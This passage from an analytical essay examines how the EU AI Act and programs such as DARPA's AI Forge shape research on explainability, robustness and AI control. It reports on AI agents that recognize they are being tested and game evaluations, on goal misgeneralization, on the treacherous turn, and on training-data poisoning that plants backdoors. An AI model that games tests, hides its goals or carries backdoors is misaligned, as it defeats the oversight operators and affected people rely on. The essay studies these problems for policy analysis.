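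The act's main technical requirements cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and certain products. Article 13, the act's transparency rule, requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output." A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a bank. The developer must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable." A developer could therefore argue that a model with no such features still complies, as long as the bank can interpret its scores in some other way.

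Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements are close to what DARPA meant by appropriate trust in its Explainable AI program.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, names data poisoning and adversarial examples, so European law now covers problems that GARD's teams studied. But GARD's teams had numerical targets, whereas developers in Europe have to work out what "appropriate" means. The act also treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity, while machine learning researchers usually call resistance to them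 robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, set out to connect the legal terms with the technical research.

Article 86 of the act also creates an explicit right to explanation. The consumer organization BEUC takes some of the credit for it in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, affected people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output. A deployer such as a bank owes its customer an explanation but depends on the system's developer for the information.

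Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards meant to tell developers how to comply weren't ready, with the new start date depending on when the standards became available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Articles 13, 14 and 15 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products.

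Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the general start date, August 2, 2026, unchanged. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules on which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. Few people are therefore likely to benefit from the new right before 2028.

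### European research calls on trustworthy AI

The EU funded research on a right to explanation while lawyers still disagreed about whether that right existed. NL4XAI, a training network led by the University of Santiago de Compostela, started in 2019 with about €2.8 million. It trained 11 doctoral researchers to build systems that explain themselves in ordinary language, and its organizers cited the GDPR's right to explanation as one reason for the project.

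TAILOR, a much larger network, took its theme from the 2019 guidelines, and its full name includes "Foundations of Trustworthy AI." It received about €12 million from 2020. Linköping University led more than 50 partners, who worked on explainability, robustness, fairness, privacy and accountability. They produced a research roadmap and a handbook that defines the main terms. Both help coordinate the field, but neither gives developers a test of compliance with the law.

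The wording of the law and the research calls became very similar in 2021. In June, two months after proposing the AI Act, the Commission published a Horizon Europe call titled "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI." Robustness is in the title of the bill's Article 15, and transparency is in the title of Article 13. The overlap shows how easily a policy aim can become a research topic when one institution is responsible for both. It doesn't prove that the bill caused the call, since the Commission wrote both and the 2019 guidelines already used these words.

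SAFEXPLAIN, a project funded under this call, received about €3.9 million. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led it, and the partners worked on AI for cars, trains and spacecraft. They developed a procedure for building and checking machine-learning components under existing safety standards, along with software that monitors those components. The project's explanations were mainly for engineers and safety assessors, and would be of little use to someone who wanted to know why they were refused a loan.

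That difference in audience comes from the legal texts. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) includes a table that matches EU rules with types of explanation. The GDPR gives individuals a right to information about the model's logic. Official guidance on testing algorithms instead calls for formal verification, aimed at designers, programmers and certifiers.

### Certification and the French programs

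Certification gives companies a stronger commercial reason to pay for research. An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a plane until the regulator has certified it, whereas a lender can issue loans using a model it can't explain, at least until a customer complains. DARPA's Assured Autonomy teams found that neural networks don't fit the usual rules for aircraft software.

France has invested heavily in this problem, especially around Toulouse, where Airbus has its headquarters. The government chose the city in 2019 for one of its four national AI institutes, ANITI, which made certifiable AI a central theme. The related DEEL project brought university researchers together with aerospace and transport companies in France and Canada. In 2021, its certification group published a white paper on machine learning in certified systems. The paper listed explainability, robustness and the difficulty of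 writing a specification among the main challenges.

DEEL also released public software libraries. Xplique collects explanation methods such as heat maps for images, and deel-lip helps developers train networks whose outputs can't change by more than the input does. Suppose such a network gives "runway" a score 1.0 higher than any other label. A disturbance of size 0.4 can lower that score by at most 0.4 and raise another by at most 0.4, so "runway" keeps the highest score. An engineer can give this argument to a certifier without running a slow proof on the finished network. But the guarantee covers only small disturbances, and the restriction can make a network less accurate.

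A larger program, Confiance.ai, ran from 2021 to 2024 with about €45 million. Its partners included Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, which supplied problems from their own products. The program produced a method for engineering trustworthy systems and a catalog of tools. The companies' involvement made the results more likely to be used, but it also favored problems that large manufacturers already had. No comparable group of companies was seeking better explanations for people refused credit.

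Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but aviation authorities remain in charge of certification (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Machinery is moving to a similar arrangement, with its own AI requirements due to apply by August 2028. Researchers who want to influence these rules will therefore have to deal with each industry's engineers and regulators as well as the AI Act.

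### Do explanation rules produce better explanations?

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules help developers write good explanations. The 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, most with some data science experience. After about four hours of teaching on explanations, they completed an assignment of about eight hours on an imaginary device that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They wrote general information about the device and an explanation of an individual result.

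In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 students one of six versions of a policy based on the US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Some students got a single sentence and others a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave human dignity as the policy's purpose, some gave cooperation between people and AI, and some gave no purpose. Neither the level of detail nor the stated purpose made much difference. Almost all the students (98%) highlighted parts of the eye image, often without describing what the highlights meant. One student printed the raw numbers for the top row of pixels.

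In the second experiment, 70 students got the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance improved on most points, but only 20% said what personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met the policy's requirement for language a 13- or 14-year-old could read. The researchers judged that 88% of the students' solutions would probably make no sense to people without machine learning expertise. Enforcement didn't noticeably help with this, but it did lead more students to consider how nurses would use the device.

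This is fairly good evidence that a written rule won't turn an ordinary developer into a good explainer, but weaker evidence about European law. The students had no access to doctors or patients, and a grade is a much smaller incentive than a fine of 4% of global revenue. A company could also hire designers to write the explanations. The second group took the course in a different semester and knew who their readers were, so enforcement wasn't the only difference between the groups. The researchers also rated the explanations themselves rather than testing them with patients.

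Still, the Austrian credit case fits the same pattern. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer some information, and Vienna's city authorities decided this was enough, even though it didn't explain her score. She had to go back to court to get more.

Most of the students used standard explanation software competently but had trouble imagining what a patient would want to know. One of the better answers was a fairly plain statement that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and that the patient should see a specialist urgently. That is probably what most patients need. But it doesn't explain how the model reached its result, so a similar answer about a credit score would not satisfy the CJEU.

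## AI Forge: a joint defense and science program on interpretability, control and robustness

AI Forge, DARPA's newest program on these subjects, also grew out of a policy document, America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies but does not have the force of law. Its text, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2025), describes the president's vision as "global AI dominance." One sentence on page 9 recommends that DARPA lead a research program on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" with NSF and CAISI, the government's AI testing center. AI control here means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend.

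The White House wanted this research so that the military could make more use of AI. According to its reasoning, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), developers understand language models in general terms but often can't explain a particular output. They therefore can't easily predict what a model will do, which makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. The White House also wanted agencies to prioritize the same subjects in basic research. Breaking Defense reported that it also recommended hackathons in which outside experts attack the government's AI systems and report what they find.

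People who work on AI risks had been asking for something similar before the plan came out. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a proposal for the plan to list AI assurance and security as research priorities, and named DARPA among the agencies with relevant expertise. After the plan's release, the legal research group LawAI judged that all three recommendations would probably help make advanced AI more secure. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed the DARPA program and hoped it would address problems that industry neglects, such as interactions among several AI agents.

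In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because of the September order on the term "super intelligence" described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still use the old term, and AI Forge has kept its name.

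The center tests commercial models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and has voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It helped guide AI Forge's agenda and is one of the program's sponsors.

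### Who wrote the agenda

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Government officials also attended, including chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. Participants agreed on a set of research challenges, which DARPA published that June in *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*. The report's writers also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA did not name the companies in the report.

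Academics seem to have had little part in choosing the challenges. DARPA mentions none at the workshop, and in its June 1 announcement it credited the report to experts from industry and government. Professors may have had some influence through NSF, or through their published work, which DARPA calls "promising" in the passage on what causes a model's behavior. But their formal role began only after the list was finished, when DARPA invited them to propose solutions.

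In the GARD call, DARPA justified the program with a survey of published attacks and defenses, so an outside researcher could check whether the field had the gaps that DARPA described. By contrast, DARPA cites only one document in the AI Forge report, the Action Plan. The challenges may well be the right ones, but readers have to rely on the workshop's judgment.

NSF's motive for AI Forge also differs from its motive for its program on safe learning systems, which excluded work that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said in the agency's announcement that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security and for Americans in general.

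### What DARPA wants researchers to do

The June report has 15 challenges, five in each of three "thrusts."

In the interpretability thrust, DARPA wants explanations that people can act on. It criticizes many current methods for showing only that some feature mattered, and wants to know which mechanism inside a model caused a decision. Suppose a model that reads sensor data reports a missile launch, and a researcher finds that one internal feature was active at the time. That might be a coincidence. To show that the feature caused the report, the researcher would have to change the feature, see the report change too, and then correctly predict what the model does with new data. During the Explainable AI program, researchers did an early version of this by switching off groups of neurons in image generators.

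Another challenge concerns failures that build up slowly. For example, an AI agent that orders spare parts might misread one inventory record, order too few tires for the next two weeks, and leave a squadron unable to fly. DARPA wants investigators to be able to trace the shortage back to the misread record without examining the model's internals, which a buyer may not have access to.

DARPA also wants software that explains a model automatically and adapts the explanation to the reader, since experts can't analyze every model by hand. It warns that such software could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much, so the explanations need continual checking. Of the other two challenges in this thrust, one covers the goals, plans and memory of AI agents, and the other covers the evaluation of AI systems that do science.

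DARPA says researchers must measure all this with benchmarks relevant to military missions. It doesn't ask for user studies, which the managers of the Explainable AI program had called the gold standard. That omission is strange in a thrust meant to help operators. A benchmark without human participants would probably not have shown how badly people predicted the agent's behavior in Oregon State's strategy game.

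The control thrust has broader aims. DARPA wants models that recognize when a task is beyond their abilities and ask a person for guidance. It wants buyers to be able to tell exactly what they are running and what has changed since the last version. It also wants agents to stay within the limits people set, operators to be able to correct them without disrupting a mission, and tests to predict how an agent will perform in use. DARPA hopes this work will help people keep control of future, more capable systems.

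The adversarial robustness thrust covers a much more active attacker than GARD did. GARD's teams mostly defended a finished model against an altered picture or recording. DARPA now expects attackers, including AI systems making thousands of attempts per second, to interact with a system over time, learn its weaknesses and change their approach. Researchers are also supposed to protect groups of agents when an enemy has taken over some of them.

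DARPA's approach to backdoors assumes that nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet. IARPA's TrojAI teams responded to the same problem by scanning finished models. AI Forge also aims to develop sensitive tests for backdoors, as well as training methods that limit the damage bad data can do.

One robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning after the military starts using them. An enemy could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it misleading data. DARPA writes that the benefits of continual learning "outweigh the risks," and asks for research on making it secure. A researcher who thinks the military should instead retrain its models periodically and test them each time would have trouble fitting that view into a proposal.

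None of AI Forge's 15 challenges has a numerical target. GARD's targets had problems, such as the nearly unreachable one for sound and video, but they let outsiders see when a defense had fallen short. In AI Forge, each team will have to propose its own measure of success, or DARPA will have to supply one later.

### Ideas from alignment research

AI Forge includes the question of whether an AI agent has the right goals, which GARD excluded. Some of the report's vocabulary comes directly from alignment research.

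The clearest case is goal misgeneralization, a term alignment researchers generally use for a system that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a rescue drone trains on exercises in which every survivor wears an orange vest. After a real earthquake, it flies skillfully from one orange object to the next and ignores people dressed in gray, because it learned to look for orange instead of people.

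DARPA defines the term a little differently, as a learned capability that "fails catastrophically when the model encounters a new situation." That sounds more like a drone that gets lost in smoke than one that looks for orange. The two failures need different tests. An ordinary test in smoke would reveal the first, because the drone would do its job visibly worse. The drone that looks for orange could do very well in every exercise until somebody thought to change the clothes. DARPA probably has both failures in mind, since it describes misgeneralization as a failure of intent and elsewhere in the report worries about agents whose learned goals diverge from what their operators want. But a team could satisfy its definition by working only on the easier problem of drones that get lost in smoke.

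DARPA also mentions agents that "learn they are in a test environment" and game the evaluation. This behavior resembles the treacherous turn that TrojAI's evaluators studied. DARPA therefore asks for tests for deception and for goals that drift over time, along with estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes.

A third idea is scalable oversight, alignment researchers' term for overseeing systems that know more than their overseers. DARPA raises it in connection with science, where an AI system might propose a chemistry theory that no human expert can judge with confidence, and the experiment to settle the question might take years. DARPA suggests combining the judgment of experts and AI evaluators, and testing whether the evaluators are reliable. The same difficulty would arise if an AI system produced a battle plan.

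Other parts of the agenda are plainly military. DARPA wants agents that can work with data at several levels of classification without leaking any between levels. They must connect to old computer systems and meet certification standards. They must also act faster than people can supervise them in the usual way, in situations where someone may die.

That last need is in tension with the rest. Someone who worries about alignment might conclude that a system too fast for people to keep up with shouldn't make life-or-death decisions. DARPA takes the speed as given and asks how to make it safe. I don't think either position is silly, since an enemy missile leaves little time for deliberation, but they lead to different judgments about which research is useful.

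### The second list

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. By late November 2026, the program's website, run by the software company GovSignals, showed a second list with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth thrust, AI assurance. This comparison draws on DARPA's June report and on GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*:

| Thrust | June 2026 | Second cycle |
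|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes inside a model; slow failures; automated explanations; agents; AI systems that do science | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Steerability; records of a system's origins; limits on agents; correction during use; predictive tests | Enforcing authorized limits; steerability as objectives change; control of autonomous research |
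| Adversarial robustness | Compromised training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available after a compromise |
| Assurance | – | Checking scientific results beyond human expertise; justifying trust in a system over time |

Judging by the titles, the assurance thrust mostly groups old problems under a new heading. The challenge on scientific results came from interpretability, where it never fit very well. The challenge on justifying trust over time resembles June's challenges on predictive tests and benchmarks. It is also close to the goal of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, a safety argument that changes while a vehicle is running.

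The most notable addition is control of AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own. In June, DARPA mentioned a misbehaving "AI scientist" only as an example within another challenge. Groups of agents, the subject O'Brien had hoped to see, and continual learning no longer have their own challenges, though both could still come up under the broader headings.

Frequent revision makes sense in a field that moves this quickly, but DARPA will revise the list a team starts with about twice during its 12-month project.

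### The rules of the competition

On June 1, 2026, DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe their capabilities. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorized by a senior administrator, and had to rank the three thrusts by interest. Professors could not respond individually. At the University of Colorado Boulder, the central research office collected information from staff and prepared a joint response, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. DARPA warned in *AI Forge Program* (2026) that experts from AI companies might read the responses.

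DARPA received nearly 130 responses and said they validated an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. The responses are weak evidence of such demand, because writing eight pages takes a university little effort and responding put it on DARPA's list of interested institutions.

By late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions. The list includes all seven universities that led teams in the Explainable AI program, West Point, and many colleges that rarely appear in the machine learning literature, but not Stanford or Princeton. The same page lists 13 government sponsors, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI.

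Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the competition, posts a call and collects five-page abstracts. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day," then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and after 12 months the teams demonstrate their results to the council. It is unclear whether any companies or professors sit on the council.

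A university can submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If several arrive, the reviewers read only the first that meets the requirements. A small college can therefore submit as many abstracts as MIT, but a university with four strong interpretability groups has to choose one before DARPA sees any abstracts. A professor whose group isn't chosen can still join another university's team as a co-leader.

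DARPA first suggested budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. It then capped first-cycle projects at $1.5 million each, including overhead. If a university's overhead adds 55% to its direct costs, about $970,000 is left for salaries, tuition and travel. That is still a lot for one year, given that NSF's largest awards for safe learning systems had the same $1.5 million ceiling but covered up to four years.

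The short schedule is harder on students. A doctoral student could write a thesis during GARD, but an AI Forge project will end before most students have finished their second paper. Universities may therefore give the work to postdocs and students already doing similar research, which would favor existing lines of research over new ones.

Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as a technical lead, but each needs a written justification and DARPA's approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents have to file the same paperwork. DARPA is much less restrictive about who can use the results. It wants teams to release them under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify them.

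All the work must qualify as fundamental research, so a team studying leaks between classification levels will presumably have to use invented secrets. This leaves the same gap between public research and military systems as in GARD.

Teams get cloud access to companies' models and computing power, and these costs don't count toward the main budget. This could be the program's biggest attraction, because few universities can afford to experiment on the largest models. Its usefulness depends on the kind of access. With ordinary credits, a team can send a model prompts and read its answers, which is enough to study slow failures from the outside. To find the mechanism behind a decision, researchers need to see and change the model's internal activity. If companies don't allow that, interpretability teams will have to use models with public weights, which they could do without AI Forge.

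There is no public sign that any university has won an award. In late August, the program's website listed no active projects or published results, although the site that GovSignals runs for DARPA already described the first cycle as closed. DARPA's program page still named no winners in late October. The council may have chosen winners by then, since contracts take time to negotiate, but there are no findings yet.

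### Do AI companies neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by claiming that the challenges it addresses have no immediate commercial payoff and are therefore "underfunded and under-explored." That claim is hard to reconcile with the research AI companies publish on the broad subjects of interpretability, control and robustness.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers identified millions of features inside a Claude model, many of which matched recognizable concepts, and altered some to see how the model's behavior would change. Google DeepMind released free tools that year for similar research on its Gemma models. Both efforts are close to DARPA's challenge on the causes of a model's decisions. In an oversight experiment OpenAI reported in 2023, a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic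 and OpenAI have both published evidence that their models sometimes recognize when they are being tested.

Companies supplied some of the premises of DARPA's report. DARPA warns that a very small, constant number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor, however large the training set. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute had published this result in October 2025, when they found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

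This research has commercial value. A company can't sell an agent that reads customers' email if a stranger's message can take it over. DARPA describes the challenges in terms of missions, but most of the 15 would apply just as well to a bank or a hospital.

DARPA's case is stronger on the details. A company has little reason to study how its model behaves on a 30-year-old military network, or what evidence would satisfy an official who certifies weapons. Companies also mostly study their own models and decide what to publish. A university team could compare models from several companies and report results that one of them would have preferred not to publish.

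The eight companies at the workshop presumably knew which problems they weren't working on, which makes the list more credible. But they also had an interest in what it included. DARPA tells AI companies that the program lets them draw on "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" and help shape how the government verifies AI systems. A company might reasonably want public money to pay for research it would otherwise have to fund itself, and would certainly want a say in the tests its products will have to pass.

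## How sponsors' aims and researchers' preferences select the problems

Like the AI companies at DARPA's workshop, which wanted certain problems on the list, funding agencies have their own priorities. They tend to fund problems that hinder their own work. Researchers then decide which of those problems to take on and how far to change their plans.

### What each sponsor took for granted

The sponsors of the main programs made different assumptions about why an AI system fails, who should judge the result, and whether the system has the right goal:

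| Program | Assumed cause of failure | Who judges the result | Does the sponsor question the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (2016) | Ordinary errors that users can't spot | Analyst or operator | No |
| European rules and related calls (from 2016) | Opaque, unfair or unreliable decisions | Citizen, regulator or certifier | Sometimes |
| Assured Autonomy (2017) | Unfamiliar conditions | Certifier | No |
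| GARD (2019) | An enemy who alters the input | Military evaluator | No |
| TrojAI (2019) | An enemy who altered the model | Buyer of the model | Only if an enemy changed it |
| NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) | Unfamiliar conditions, occasionally the model's goals | Scientific reviewers | Occasionally |
| AI Forge (2026) | An enemy, unfamiliar conditions or the model's goals | Operator and certifier | The model's goal, but not the operator's |

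A bank's model that turns down everyone from one neighborhood illustrates the distinction in the last row. The bank may have wanted that, or it may have wanted a fair model and got one that learned something else. AI Forge deals only with gaps between what operators want and what the model does. DARPA includes badly written objectives (goal misspecification) among the causes of such gaps, but it treats the operator's intent as the standard to meet. In Europe, the person asking for an explanation is often someone the decision went against, who didn't choose the bank's aims and may well object to them.

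Sponsors' aims help explain why research on attackers and user trust got money early. A defense agency usually starts with a job it wants done, such as finding tanks in photographs. An enemy can use a sticker to stop the system from doing that job, and an analyst who ignores correct alarms can make the system useless. The agency can pay for research on both problems without reconsidering the job. It can also measure progress fairly easily, by attacking a classifier or by testing whether people know when to rely on it. A wrong goal is harder to detect, because the system may pass every test its designers thought of.

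Until about 2020, defense officials considered deep learning unsuitable for military problems, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), which studied Pentagon funding calls from a collection of 7,187 documents issued between 2007 and 2023. In one 2018 call, officials complained of its "crippling fragility," and in several calls they told applicants not to use it. An agency that wants to use a technology but considers it fragile has an obvious reason to fund research on making it more robust.

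A competing explanation is that the technology changed. An image classifier in 2016 had no goal beyond choosing a label, so there was little risk of it learning the wrong goal. Mistaken goals matter much more for agents that plan and act, which companies were already selling when AI Forge arrived. I think this explains a good deal of the delay, but it can't explain all of it. The Explainable AI program paid for work on game-playing agents that learned from rewards, and in 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published a well-known list of safety problems that included agents gaming their rewards. DARPA could therefore have funded work on mistaken goals at the time.

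Several defense programs did not assume an enemy, including Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, which both came before GARD. DARPA's early programs all took the operator's aims for granted. Even in the GARD call, DARPA said it also wanted systems to withstand the disturbances of real-world operation, though it excluded research on ordinary noise.

TrojAI is another exception. Its evaluators studied mistaken goals before AI Forge, in experiments on the treacherous turn. This work fit the program because a hidden goal can look much like a backdoor. For one AI Forge challenge, DARPA similarly borrows the "zero-trust" principle from computer security and asks researchers to contain an agent on the assumption that it may be untrustworthy. Research on mistaken goals seems to get defense money most easily when researchers can treat the model itself as a possible enemy.

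NSF's program is a different kind of counterexample. It shows that a sponsor can put a problem in a call without getting many people to work on it. The call included unintended objectives three years before AI Forge, but most of the winning projects were about controlling machines.

### Who is willing to take defense money

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. News coverage of this and similar protests gave the impression that AI specialists in general were unwilling to work with the military.

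For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed people with AI skills at US companies on behalf of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and 160 responded. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

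The purpose of the project made a large difference. Each respondent read about one imaginary contract and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people asked about helping to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 18 (86%) were willing, compared with 8 of the 19 (42%) asked about augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in battle. The groups were very small, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

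Respondents most often chose interesting problems as a benefit of defense work, and discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the results as a drawback. A majority said they would be more willing to do such work if the money were only for basic research, and just over 40% said the same about defensive applications.

The survey's response rate was 4%, so the people who answered may have had unusual views. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that didn't mention defense or national security, and this didn't noticeably change the response rate, which is mildly reassuring. A larger RAND survey from 2021 found a similar pattern, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, though only about 1% of the people contacted responded. Most of its 1,178 respondents, who were software engineers, were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable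 with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

Research on robustness and explainability has most of the features these respondents said they liked. The problems are interesting, DARPA lets teams publish, and protecting models from being tricked at least appears defensive. A researcher who would refuse to build a targeting system might be happy to study why classifiers fail. This could be one reason defense agencies have found universities so willing to work on these subjects.

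The surveys covered people in industry, so they provide only indirect evidence about professors and students. Refusing military funding may be harder at a university that depends on it. Widder and colleagues point out that Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. One of them, Gururaja, works there and acknowledges in the same paper that the military partly funds his research.

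People's views of the military may also affect which questions researchers in a program study. In the CSET survey, half of those who felt positive about defense projects saw advancing the Pentagon's mission as a benefit, while nobody who felt negative did. If academics choose projects along the same lines, those most likely to question a military system's purpose will be the least likely to apply.

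### Relabeling planned work

Researchers who apply can still decide how much to change their work to fit the call. Suppose a group already plans to study how household robots should explain themselves. It could write a proposal about drones, do nearly the same experiments, and mention drones in the introduction to each paper. This is relabeling, because the researchers change the description but not the work. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, makes a related distinction between strategies for obtaining money and changes to the content of research.

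Relabeling is tempting because it takes almost no effort to write a new title and introduction, while actually changing direction is hard. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that it takes a substantial amount of money to get medical researchers to move even slightly away from their usual topics.

Good evidence of how often researchers relabel their work is hard to find. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, argue that competition for grants pushes people into misleading behavior, such as asking for money for work already partly done. They admit that many of the practices they discuss lack published evidence, and that they have engaged in some of them.

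*Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) later surveyed 704 researchers, most of them in Europe, who had applied to funders, reviewed proposals or served on selection panels. About 75% admitted to overstating their confidence in a proposal's predictions at least sometimes, and 28% did so regularly. About 21% regularly used funds improperly at the end of a project. These figures show that proposals and spending reports are unreliable guides to what researchers do, but they don't measure how common relabeling is.

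In 1921, the German biochemist Otto Warburg sent a funder a one-sentence proposal, "I require 10,000 marks," and got the full amount. Serrano Velarde (2018) tells this story in *The Way We Ask for Money*, a study of 80 successful German proposals written between 1975 and 2005. By the 1990s, competition had grown, and applicants were working much harder to assure readers that their projects would succeed. Serrano Velarde argues that applicants idealize their projects by emphasizing whatever they think the funder and reviewers value. The applicants in the study could choose their own subjects, so people answering a call with a set topic have an additional reason to adjust how they describe their work.

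Publication records provide more indirect evidence. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports that in Norway and Switzerland, papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus than the researchers' other work, but the researchers' output as a whole shifted no more than it did under grants with no set topic. This pattern is consistent with relabeling, in which researchers credit each grant with whichever papers happen to suit it. It is also consistent with researchers doing some new work for the sponsor and otherwise carrying on as before.

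A sponsor steers research mainly by choosing among proposals. If applicants can change a proposal without changing the work, the choice depends partly on how they describe that work. Suppose an agency funds ten projects on explainable AI for drones, but seven of the groups would have run the same experiments under another name. The agency's annual report lists all ten, though the funding changed the direction of only three. The agency may then conclude that enough researchers are working on its problem and turn to another.

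Some programs are much harder to satisfy by redescribing existing work. Presenting an old classifier as a defense against deception wouldn't raise its accuracy when GARD's evaluators attacked it. GARD's requirement to cover sound or video also pushed teams into work that many of them would probably not have chosen. TrojAI's detectors had to work on models the teams had never seen. NSF relied more on what applicants wrote, so borrowing the call's language helped more. AI Forge may be especially easy to enter with existing work, since it has no numerical targets and its projects last only a year.

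Relabeling can benefit research by letting people continue with what they know and by limiting the damage when an agency picks a poor topic. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that moving researchers away from familiar areas could make their work less influential. It also cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. An agency might reasonably accept some relabeling to get experienced teams, as long as it doesn't count all their work as its achievement.

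Sponsors also adjust their language to suit researchers. In successive versions of a 2013 call from the Pentagon's social science program, officials changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation," the name of an algorithm popular at the time. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* gives other examples of techniques that appeared in calls soon after they became fashionable in universities. It calls the relationship "mutual enlistment" because each side recruits the other to its own agenda. A match between a call and a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the researchers followed the sponsor's lead.

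### Does safer military AI count as safety work?

Some critics think researchers should be much more worried about what the sponsor wants. If soldiers won't use a weapon because they don't trust it, making it explainable and robust removes a reason not to use it. On this view, the research mainly helps the military automate more of its work, so calling it safety research is misleading.

Widder and colleagues say that the label "basic research" lets scientists avoid moral questions about how the military will use their work. In one fellowship call, for example, the sponsor offers freedom to do research with no specific application, but also asks for work related to national security and for students trained "for the defense workforce." At Carnegie Mellon, people debating the ethics of military funding counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the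 university hadn't put weapons on it.

DARPA was open about its aims in its 2022 call for ANSR, a program combining neural networks with written rules. It said that trust was "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy" and listed benefits including faster missions and keeping soldiers farther from danger. It is equally open about AI Forge, saying that reliable records of where a model came from would allow the military to deploy AI "at scale with both speed and confidence."

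This part of the objection can be put in numbers:

expected mistakes = number of uses × chance of a mistake per use

Suppose a targeting system makes a mistake 10% of the time, so commanders use it only 100 times and it makes 10 mistakes. Researchers then cut the rate to 2%. If commanders respond by using the system 1,000 times, it makes 20 mistakes, so the total harm from mistakes doubles even though each use is five times safer. The research reduces total harm only if commanders use the system fewer than 500 times.

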